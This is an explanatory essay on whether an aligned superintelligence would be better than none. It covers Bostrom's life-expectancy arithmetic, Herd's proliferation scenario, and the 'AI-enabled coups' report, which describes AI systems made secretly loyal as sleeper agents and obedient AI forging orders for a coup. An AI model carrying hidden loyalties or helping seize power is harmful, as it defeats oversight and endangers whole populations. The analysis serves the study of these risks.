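# Would Solving Alignment Make Advanced AI Better Than Not Building It?

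## What is being compared

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a collective of them, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but many of the leading AI companies say they intend to. Because such a system might pursue goals its makers never chose, researchers work on alignment, which roughly means getting the system to do what its makers intend. Much of the debate about superintelligence concerns what happens if alignment fails. The question here is whether, if alignment succeeds, a world with a superintelligence would be better than a world that never builds one, builds one much later, or stops at narrower AI.

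People who answer differently often disagree about facts, such as how dangerous the world already is. But often they mean different things by "aligned", or imagine different worlds without advanced AI.

### Superintelligence

The usual definitions of superintelligence set a minimum level of ability but no maximum. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from a non-profit that campaigns on technological risk, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system slightly better than each expert in her own field would come close to meeting that definition, while one that could outthink all of humanity combined would far exceed it. A superintelligence also doesn't have to be a single mind. Thousands of copies of a system, each thinking hundreds of times faster than a person, might together do what no single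 copy could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a case for building it, doesn't draw an exact line because, he says, his argument doesn't depend on where the line falls.

Superintelligence is defined by great ability, which leaves open whether it would deliver the benefits people hope for. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) challenges the claim that it is worth temporarily worsening known problems, such as climate change, to reach a superintelligence that will then solve them. The paper argues that there is too little reason to believe a system capable of this is close. How close it is matters for deciding when to build, but the comparison here depends on whether the system would deliver the hoped-for benefits.

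### Aligned with what

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Paul Christiano, 2018) gives a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano's example is an assistant who believes her employer likes apples and buys some, when he prefers oranges. She is aligned because she is trying to please him, even though she is wrong about what he likes. Alignment in this sense describes an AI's motives, not its knowledge or competence, and Christiano notes that an aligned AI might even build an unaligned one by mistake. He also sets aside the problem of working out what the right thing to do is. This narrow sense is called intent alignment, meaning that the system reliably tries to do what its operators want. Value alignment is more demanding, because it requires the system to pursue what is good for people in general, whoever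 operates it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers six things an AI might follow and finds problems with most of them. An AI that follows instructions literally may do what was asked with bad results, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. Following intentions is better, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel. An AI could instead infer preferences from behaviour, but people choose things that harm them, and people who have had little all their lives often learn to want little. It could also act on the preferences a person would have if rational and well informed, or on the person's objective interests. But stealing may be in a person's interest, and that doesn't entitle them to steal. Gabriel therefore settles on values, meaning what an individual or a society believes the system morally ought to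 do, which leaves the difficult question of which values to use and who picks them.

For the comparison with a world without superintelligence, three targets are enough.

- Task preferences: the system does the jobs people give it, in the way they would like them done. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to aim here, since customers pay for finished tasks and it is fairly easy to collect examples of good work. This is the everyday form of intent alignment.
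- Human values: the system acts on what people in general actually hold to be good.
- Idealised values: the system acts on what people would hold to be good if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, called a version of this "coherent extrapolated volition".

An owner who wants to overthrow his country's government and rule it himself could use a superintelligence that serves him faithfully. If the system is aligned to his task preferences, it works out which officers will waver, forges the orders, drafts the broadcast and succeeds. It has not malfunctioned, and by Christiano's definition alignment is solved. A developer can train the system to refuse such requests, but the refusal then reflects the developer's wishes, so it offers little protection if the developer is the one planning the coup.

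If the target is human values, the system refuses, because nearly everyone else in the country would object. But this protection depends on what people value. Suppose the owner asks for help persecuting an unpopular minority, and most of his compatriots approve. Gabriel points out that some preferences about how others live are malicious, so a system that simply adds up people's preferences may help the owner.

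A system aligned with idealised values would also refuse the persecution, provided that knowledge and reflection would turn people against it and that the system idealises everyone's values, not just the owner's. The second condition matters because full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, a point Gabriel takes from Hume, so a better-informed tyrant may simply be a more effective one. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator. That leaves out the political question of how people who disagree could settle on principles for a system that affects all of them.

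Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that we can first get a system to follow intentions and load in the values later. Reinforcement learning, a common training method in which a system learns by maximising a numerical reward, fits moral theories that maximise something. It fits less well with theories on which people have rights that no total can override. The methods that secure obedience may therefore narrow the range of values anyone can install afterwards. Gabriel raises this as a possibility, and about the methods of 2020, but it is enough to show that intent alignment does not automatically produce value alignment.

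Humans may also be unable to say what they want from something so much more capable than they are. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. In one version, the humans do only tasks that ants can grasp, such as building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. This leaves most of their abilities unused, and because they never study anything else, nobody knows what to do when the ants begin dying of a disease. In another version, a council of humans tries to determine what ants would want if they understood physics, which leaves the humans to make most of the decisions. The council ends up sending some ants off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at an accelerated pace. Conitzer finds no fully satisfactory arrangement, though he allows that many people who talk about aligning superintelligence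 may have in mind a smaller gap than the one between humans and ants.

The comparison is most interesting for intent alignment, because the outcome then depends on who gives the system orders and what they ask for. If "aligned" instead means that the system brings about whatever humanity would want on full reflection, the aligned world is good more or less by definition.

### The possible worlds

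A world may end up with an aligned superintelligence, a misaligned one or none. A misaligned superintelligence pursues ends that nobody wanted, and people cannot stop it. Solving alignment is supposed to prevent this outcome.

"Not building it" could mean at least three things. Humanity might never build a superintelligence. It might build one much later, after decades or centuries of preparation. Or it might settle for narrower AI that is very good at particular kinds of work but doesn't surpass people in general.

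Most well-known proposals for a ban are proposals to delay superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global prohibition, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what is presumably a very long delay. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Solving alignment would do much to bring about the scientific consensus but would not by itself secure the public support. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration that Bostrom recommends abhorrent "given the present circumstances", which leaves open the possibility that it could be acceptable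 in other circumstances.

The comparison depends on whether "not building it" means delaying advanced AI or never building it. A world that waits a century before building it may still get most of the benefits, if it survives that long, while a world that never builds it gives them up.

None of these options means a world without today's AI. In the announcement accompanying the statement, the Future of Life Institute says that AI tools could help people flourish and help solve pressing problems, and it wants to keep them.

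In such a world, medicine, engineering and weapons keep improving with AI's help, and whatever hazards narrower AI brings remain.

### Risk on both sides

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Extinction alone is not an adequate definition. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it happens early. A catastrophe may also leave everyone alive. One example is a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove. This would be a case of lock-in, which is a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse.

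Background risk, or state risk, is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe in a world without superintelligence, for example from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. It accumulates for as long as the world stays in that state. Transition risk is the one-off chance that creating superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe. Solving alignment removes the part of transition risk that comes from misalignment, but leaves the risks of misuse, war and seizure of power. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) treats state risk and transition risk separately, and discusses the hypothesis that humanity is in a "time of perils" that will end in either ruin or lasting safety.

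These risks, together with the quality of the futures on offer, give a simple condition. With alignment solved, building is better when

(1 − k) × G > (1 − d) × H

Here k is the remaining transition risk, and d is the chance of existential catastrophe without superintelligence over the same period. Assuming no catastrophe, G is the value of the future with an aligned superintelligence, and H is the value of the future without superintelligence. Each side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of the future that follows, with catastrophe counted as zero.

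If k is 20%, d is 10%, and H is set to 1, the left side is 0.8 × G and the right side is 0.9, so G must exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Building carries twice the risk, but it is still the better option if the future it leads to is more than an eighth better. If k were 50% and d stayed at 10%, G would have to exceed 1.8. If k and d were equal, any improvement would be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, and estimates of the real background risk vary widely.

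The length of the period matters a lot. A background risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to about 10% over a century and about 20% over 220 years, when d equals the k in the example. This comparison assumes that a successful transition reduces the yearly risk to almost nothing. If it doesn't, k should include the risk that remains afterwards. The zero is also a simplification, since a permanent tyranny full of suffering could be worse than extinction.

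G and H also depend on whose lives count, so two people who agree on k and d can still disagree about whether to build. On the person-affecting view, the only interests that matter are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Ordinary deaths then weigh heavily against waiting. Bostrom, whose calculation of life expectancy takes this view, says that disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people a day. On the impersonal view, future lives count even if their existence depends on our choice. Extinction then destroys every generation that would have followed as well as the people alive at the time, so a small reduction in its probability can justify a long delay.

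### Three positions

One position is that an aligned superintelligence is better than none. Another is that alignment alone is not enough. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes this view and calls for preparing for the full range of changes that advanced AI would bring. A third position is that humanity should not build a superintelligence even if it would be aligned.

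## The case that an aligned superintelligence is better than none

People who favour building an aligned superintelligence offer two main reasons. It could save people alive today, who will otherwise die of old age or disease, and it could protect the long-term future from dangers such as nuclear war. A person can accept one reason and reject the other, either because they give no weight to future generations or because they think eighty years of life is long enough for anyone.

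### Life extension

Opponents of superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because it treats the status quo as safe. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette stays healthy, but by Bostrom's count 170,000 people already die each day, or about 62 million a year, and everyone now alive is on course to die eventually. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and those risks add up over months. The operation carries a much larger risk on a single day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health.

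The analogy is imperfect because a patient decides about her own body, whereas a launch exposes everyone to the risk, including people who never agreed to it. This is the basis of Häggström's objection about consent. The rest of the world also carries on after a patient dies, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no later generations. The analogy leaves out that loss, so it suits the person-affecting view.

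His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07%. At a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, which here comes to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

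(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit depends heavily on how many years of life the superintelligence would add. If the new medicine added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%.

The general form also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of a year of life in each case. Since life expectancy is one divided by the yearly risk, a person can expect q₀ ÷ m₀ quality-adjusted years without superintelligence and q₁ ÷ m₁ with it. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁ ÷ m₁ is greater than q₀ ÷ m₀, and rearranging this gives the formula. In the example, m₀ is 1 ÷ 40, or 0.025, and m₁ is 1 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.0007.

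Bostrom works out the highest risk at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These figures are averages, and the acceptable risk is higher for people with fewer years left. If the medicine adds 20 years to everyone's life, a young person with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25%, because 1 − 60 ÷ 80 is 0.25. An old person with 8 years left should accept up to 71%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

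Solving alignment lowers x but doesn't change any of these limits. If x fell to zero, launching would be better whenever q₁ ÷ m₁ exceeded q₀ ÷ m₀, so any gain in the length or quality of life would be enough, even an extra month. In practice, the remaining transition risk would keep x above zero. If that risk were 20%, and all of it took the form of everyone dying at launch, a successful launch would have to raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to more than 50 to make up for it, since 0.8 × 50 is 40.

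Background risk hardly affects this calculation. Adding a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of extinction to m₀ cuts life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 years to about 38.5. Existing people are far more likely to die of heart disease or cancer than in an existential catastrophe. But if the same background risk continued after the launch, it would cut life expectancy from 1,400 years to about 580, so people who expect to live for a thousand years have a strong personal interest in making the world safe.

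The simple model treats 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Many people would disagree, and Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He therefore also considers models in which extra years are worth less to people who already have many. With the degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics, the simple model's 97% limit falls only to about 93%.

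Impatience makes a bigger difference. Suppose people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it, which is Bostrom's middle assumption. The 40 years are then worth about 18 years of life lived now, and the 1,400 years only about 33, so the limit falls to about 44%. This fits Bostrom's finding that, if waiting does not improve safety, it is best to launch at once when the risk is 20% and never to launch when it is 50%. If the medicine raises life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to about 15%, and a remaining transition risk of 20% would be too high even with alignment solved. The case for launching is therefore much stronger if superintelligence brings very long lives than if it brings modest medical progress.

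### The objection to the 97% figure

Critics argue that the model would justify killing most people for the sake of a few. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk figure can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. In the model, then, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, as long as survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. In a world of 8 billion, the certain deaths would mean killing about 7.8 billion people to extend the lives of 240 million. Most people would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares even a little about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants and rebuild.

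Bostrom replies that the simple model measures only life expectancy. In it, launching would raise the average at any risk up to 97%, but that doesn't make such a risk acceptable. The model leaves out how the extra years are distributed and the possibility that they lose value as they accumulate. He also suggests that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same.

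This is a fair description of the simple model, and the paper does say that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But the paper goes beyond life expectancy when it says in its abstract that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". The critics are right that the arithmetic alone cannot establish this claim, which also needs the ethical premise that a large enough gain for the survivors can compensate for the deaths of everyone else.

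If alignment is solved, nobody has to defend a 97% risk, but the argument relies on the same premise when the risk is smaller. A 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or more than six years of deaths at the present rate. In the model, the benefit of ending ageing far outweighs those deaths. Someone who thinks it is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people to lengthen lives can reject that conclusion without disputing any of the numbers.

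### Lowering other existential risks

On the impersonal view, a few more centuries of life for people alive today matter much less than whether humanity survives, so the argument for building a superintelligence depends on how it would affect existential risk.

Most protective technologies deal with one danger. A vaccine stops a particular disease, and a spacecraft that can deflect asteroids is no help against a war. A superintelligence might help with nearly all dangers, because it could invent the vaccine and design the spacecraft. Bostrom writes in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that it would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together. In his 2026 paper he adds that it could advise on the likely consequences of large decisions, help countries coordinate to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. How well anything could stop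 an engineered pandemic is a separate and difficult question.

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that it is safer for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, which people might use in war or terrorism. He thinks that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually. It can protect humanity against nanotechnology if it comes first, but otherwise humanity has to survive both. He concludes that the overall risk is lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

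Suppose creating a superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology carries a 10% risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. In this calculation, building superintelligence first is safer whatever the two risks are, provided that the risk of creating it doesn't depend on the date. If waiting would make superintelligence safer to create, building it second could be better.

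But this compares building earlier with building later. A world that faces nanotechnology and never builds a superintelligence has a 90% chance of surviving, compared with 80% if it builds one first. The argument from the order of arrival therefore does not support building if humanity can abstain forever. Building is safer than never building only if the transition risk is lower than all the background risk it would remove. Solving alignment could lower the transition risk enough. If the 20% risk in the example consisted of 15% from misalignment and 5% from everything else, solving alignment would take building from twice as dangerous as nanotechnology to half as dangerous.

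Yudkowsky (2008) reached a similar conclusion about the order by asking which technology would help with the other. He argued that "Friendly AI", roughly AI that is value-aligned in the sense used here, would help people deal with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology wouldn't help anyone build Friendly AI, and it might make a dangerous AI easier to build by supplying enormous computers. He also doubted that people could rely on building defences against nanotechnology first, because defence usually takes more sophistication than attack. Guns, for example, appeared centuries before bulletproof vests.

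Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* generalises the point as a principle of "differential technological development", which calls for slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it. A superintelligence could raise or lower that risk, depending largely on whether it is aligned.

Overestimating the dangers of a world without superintelligence can make almost any risk from building it look reasonable. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a forum post, Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015. He put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at more than 70% and urged people to rush to build friendly AI first. Neither the catastrophe nor the kind of nanotechnology he feared arrived. On his figures, building a superintelligence with a 60% chance of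 killing everyone would have been safer than not building one, as long as it removed the danger from nanotechnology. Solving alignment doesn't remove this source of error, because people would still have to weigh misuse and war against dangers they may have overestimated.

Yudkowsky now wants a global ban, but he and Soares do not seem to want it to last forever. Bostrom notes that they suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the planet through the transition safely. If Bostrom reads them correctly, their main objection is that a superintelligence built any time soon would almost certainly be misaligned. Someone can hold that view and campaign for a ban while still thinking that an aligned superintelligence would be better than none.

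### The version that starts from nuclear war

Nuclear weapons, unlike advanced nanotechnology, already exist. A nuclear war could start by accident or through a crisis that escalates, and financial, ecological and political crises all make such a war more likely. At an illustrative 0.5% a year, the chance of war would be about 14% over thirty years and 39% over a century. Some people argue that advanced AI would reduce existential risk overall because humanity has no other dependable way to end this danger.

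Without a superintelligence, ending war would depend on social progress. Trade and education make conquest less profitable, and people with ties abroad have more reason to keep the peace. These trends looked strong from 1991 to the mid-2010s, but then relations between the nuclear powers deteriorated within a few years. A superintelligence might find political settlements that people cannot, and it would have no nation to favour.

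A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so most of that 39% may not count as existential risk. Defenders of the argument answer that the survivors might live under militarised tyrannies that keep fighting nuclear wars. If recovery took a thousand years and a major war came every 150 years, civilisation would never recover, which would be an existential catastrophe. But this reply depends on a long chain of guesses about what societies would do after a war.

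The claim that a superintelligence would be impartial is also doubtful. An intent-aligned superintelligence controlled by a government would serve that government's interests. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power" among the technologies that a superintelligence might develop. A country that used them could end the threat of nuclear war and then dictate terms to everyone else, which might lead to a permanent tyranny. The argument from nuclear war is therefore much stronger for a superintelligence that is value-aligned, or that many countries control together, than for one that obeys a single state.

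### Whether the benefits would arrive

The arguments from life extension and from other risks both assume that a superintelligence would deliver what people hope for. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* challenges this assumption, arguing that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a system can have more of. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have different abilities suited to their lives, and a system could be brilliant in ways that don't help with human problems. A system with every mental ability in the highest degree might solve any solvable problem, but it could need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. A more limited system could be fast enough but lack a crucial ability.

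This leaves out the possibility of a system that is far better than human scientists but nowhere near the theoretical maximum. Human scientists make discoveries with brains that run on about 20 watts, so useful research doesn't require unlimited computation. The paper also cites weaknesses of existing AI, mostly from work published between 2019 and 2024. This is little evidence of what a superintelligence could do, since it would be better than people at science, planning and negotiation.

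The paper's point about coordination is harder to answer. Climate change and poverty persist partly because many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, arrive in time, and be affordable. There may be no such solution for even a superintelligence to find.

Disease is different, because nearly everyone who has cancer wants a cure. We mainly lack knowledge, which a superintelligence would be good at producing. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years assumes the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds, so reaching it would require medicine to keep people in a condition that human bodies have already been in. Better technology can also remove the need for some sacrifices. If clean energy costs less than coal, nobody has to be persuaded to give up coal for the sake of the climate. But war often happens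 because two sides want the same territory or because neither trusts the other to keep a promise, and a new invention may not change that. Doubts about coordination therefore weaken the argument from nuclear war more than the argument from life extension.

Even in medicine, intelligence doesn't remove every delay. A superintelligence could predict a therapy's effects from simulations and early signs, but cells would still take time to divide, and doctors would still have to wait thirty years to observe how patients fare over that period. Companies would also have to build factories, regulators would have to approve the treatments, and clinics would have to reach billions of people. Bostrom mentions clinical trials and the time needed to reach global scale when he discusses AI just short of human-level generality, but in his simple model, everyone's risk of death drops as soon as the launch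 succeeds.

It is easy to add a delay. If the therapies reach people D years after the launch, and the yearly risk of death stays at 1 in 40 until then, life expectancy after a successful launch is

40 × (1 − e^(−D/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−D/40)

The first part covers the years people can expect to live before the therapies arrive, and the second covers the long lives of those who survive until then. With a 20-year delay, the total is about 865 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 95%. With a 50-year delay, the total is about 430 years and the limit is about 91%. The delay changes the limit for the average person very little, but 39% of people would die during a 20-year wait. In reality these would mostly be the old and the sick, who on Bostrom's account have the most to gain from an early launch.

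The therapies might also never come. If a successful launch has a 10% chance of leading to 1,400 years of life and otherwise changes nothing, the average is 176 years and the limit is 77%. If the chance is 1%, the average is about 54 years and the limit is 25%, which is still higher than the 20% remaining risk used above. So even someone who mostly agrees with the sceptics could conclude that launching raises life expectancy. But the result then depends on a very small chance of a very large reward, and many people reasonably distrust decisions made on that basis.

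The average is the same if the therapies certainly work but only 10% of people get them. The other 90% would then have run the risk of the launch without benefiting. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would give everyone a very long and very good life. Intent alignment would not prevent the developers from building the system to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it, which Bostrom also warned might happen.

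Finally, medicine will also improve without superintelligence, especially if narrower AI is still available. Bostrom accepts that narrower systems might produce effective anti-ageing therapies, and thinks this more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. Suppose superintelligence would deliver these therapies in 10 years and narrower AI would deliver them in 50. By the formula above, people could expect about 1,100 years of life with superintelligence and 430 without it, so the highest acceptable risk would be about 61%. An aligned superintelligence with a remaining risk of 20% would still be the better choice for people alive today. But if narrower AI could deliver the therapies just as quickly, life extension would give them no reason to accept any extra risk.

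## How a catastrophe could follow even if alignment is solved

The 20% used above for the remaining transition risk was an illustration. The real figure depends on what could still go badly wrong once AI systems do what their operators want. The systems' owners might fight one another, or one owner might seize a country. Institutions might slowly stop serving people they no longer need. A developer in a hurry might not take the time to align a superintelligence, even if they knew how.

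### Proliferation

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) imagines a world in which many people own obedient AI and one owner eventually attacks the others. Herd works on alignment and thinks intent alignment is achievable, so he worries about what comes after it. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, and particularly about AGI that can make itself more intelligent.

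He expects the first such systems to take orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. Obedience also looks easier to achieve than good values, and makers can correct an obedient system when they notice a mistake.

The first owner could try to stop anyone else from building a rival system, which alignment researchers call a pivotal act. Herd doubts this would be easy if AI improves fairly slowly. An AI only somewhat better than people couldn't simply send out tiny robots to melt the world's AI chips. It would have to hack into other projects, sabotage them, and then watch everyone to prevent new ones. The sabotage might fail or escalate into nuclear war. A commenter on Herd's post adds that a pivotal act would be illegal and that AI companies generally obey the law. Governments also hesitate to take such steps. For example,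 the United States never attacked the Soviet atomic bomb project, although doing so might have preserved its nuclear monopoly.

If nobody acts, AGI spreads. Sooner or later an owner tells his system to hide, build factories that can build more factories, use them to become more intelligent, and come out once it has a weapon that will win. The factories could be underground or far from Earth. Herd thinks the first owner to do this probably wins, because it is harder to stop explosions than to set them off by surprise. The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia under the winner.

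The number of owners matters a great deal. If each of n owners has a yearly chance p of ordering such an attack, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Suppose p, the chance that a given owner attacks in a given year, is 0.1%, and every attack succeeds. The chance of disaster within thirty years is then about 24% with nine owners, as many as there are nuclear powers, and about 95% with a hundred. Herd thinks humanity could survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

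Herd compares the situation of AGI owners to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. This fits an owner who wants to rule the world, but not one who would rather share a rich and peaceful world than conquer a ruined one. An owner of the second kind does best if nobody attacks, and would attack only out of fear that somebody else is about to. Such owners could keep the peace if they were able to check on each other, and an agreement to divide the enormous gains from AI would give them less reason to attack. Herd thinks such a deal might hold among a few owners who then keep everyone else from getting AGI, but he doesn't expect it to hold once teenagers have AGI.

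One commenter argues that Herd contradicts himself. Herd says that a pivotal act is too hard for the first owner, but also that somebody's surprise attack will later succeed and decide who controls the future. An attack that permanently stops all rivals is a pivotal act, the commenter argues, so if the first owner can't carry one out, a later attacker can't either.

Herd accepts that both acts need the same capabilities, but he expects different people to use them. A decent person doesn't begin by ordering an AI to hide and build a robot army. If she can win only by starting a nuclear war, she'll put it off, and the act may kill more people the longer she waits. Someone who cares less about the deaths won't wait. So the owner who strikes first and then controls the future tends to be the worst of the owners.

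This removes the contradiction, but the argument depends on who the first owners are and how far ahead they are. A decent owner with a long lead and a plan that kills nobody could still attempt a pivotal act. Herd moved some way towards this view after the discussion. He now thinks the danger of proliferation is so obvious that the first groups with AGI will probably attempt one even if it is risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits, and use their obedient AI to work out value alignment.

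The argument also holds only if attack beats defence or a small lead in intelligence is decisive. Someone must also be able to prepare the attack cheaply or in secret, as Eli Tyre notes in a similar analysis that Herd cites. If governments own most of the world's computing power and use it to look for hidden factories, a lone attacker may not succeed. Herd's scenario closely resembles Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some inventions would by default allow civilisation to be wrecked. Both are hard to test because nobody knows which weapons remain to be invented.

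### AI-enabled coups

Coups normally need many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and most people have to turn up for work the next day. Any of them can refuse. The owner in the earlier example, who used an obedient superintelligence to overthrow his government, still had to worry about which officers would waver. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make such officers unnecessary.

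A head of state could press for military AI that puts his orders above the law. As robots replace soldiers, fewer people are in a position to disobey him. Armies will be cautious about handing weapons to machines, but they will also fear falling behind other armies.

The head of an AI company could use AI to seize power in secret. He could tell his AI workers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to the next, and eventually the armed forces would buy systems loyal to him. Researchers have already built small-scale versions of such "sleeper agents", which conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it.

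A few people could keep the best AI systems for themselves and use them to seize power. They could have millions of superintelligent AI workers hack into the army's existing robots, or design new weapons without employing human engineers who might alert the press. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

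Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar tell a story about Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a superintelligence project for the American government. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He worries that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has every later system made secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House. The story is plausible because Reeves could defend most of his decisions to himself, right up to the last one.

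A regime like this could last much longer than an ordinary dictatorship. Strikes don't hurt a ruler whose workers are machines, and he can replace even his own supporters if they become troublesome. If he rules the country that leads in AI, he may also be able to take over the rest of the world, which would lock in his rule. He might be benevolent, but people who use robots to seize a country are probably less benevolent than most. People abroad would have particular reason to worry, since, as one commenter points out, we now show little empathy for the citizens of starving or war-torn countries.

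Governments and companies could have AI systems audited for secret loyalties and built with limits that no single person can switch off. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures like these but admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. They hope leaders will agree to the measures early, while nobody knows who would end up with the most power.

Some readers of the report objected that a coup might be good news. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the value of the future, and a takeover by misaligned AI would destroy all of it. If a human takeover ended the race to build AI, and so prevented an AI takeover, anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10% might prefer the coup. Another participant in the discussion replied that a coup leader has to trust AI with the weapons, which is when a misaligned system would find it easiest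 to take over. If the AI hands power back to him, it was probably already aligned, and the coup prevented very little. This defence of coups doesn't apply when alignment is solved, because there is no AI takeover to prevent.

A coup could still prevent the kind of war Herd describes, because it leaves only one owner. Coups are easiest when one project is far ahead of the others, so Forethought wants data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and wants many parties to have access to the best AI. But each new owner is another person who might attack, so reducing the risk of a coup can increase the risk of war. A few systems controlled by several governments might be a reasonable compromise, as long as those governments don't fight or conspire with each other.

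### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them, and that AI will end this dependence. On this account, a catastrophe could follow without anyone attacking or seizing anything.

Workers in the United States have received around 60% of the country's income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. A person can buy coffee because she earns money from useful work, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it to earn money too. If AI does all this work more cheaply, wages disappear, and companies have less reason to produce what people want.

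Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers, and everyday willingness to obey the law. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and motivated armies encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. A government that gets its taxes from AI companies and uses robots as police would lose these incentives.

Even culture has had a safeguard of this kind, because ideologies tended to disappear when they ruined the communities that held them. But AI systems could keep spreading an ideology no matter how much it harmed people.

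People could try to resist, for example by electing a government that protects human jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion, which makes further protections harder to pass. A company that has people check every decision will also lose business to one that doesn't.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent either of two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live.

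Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left.

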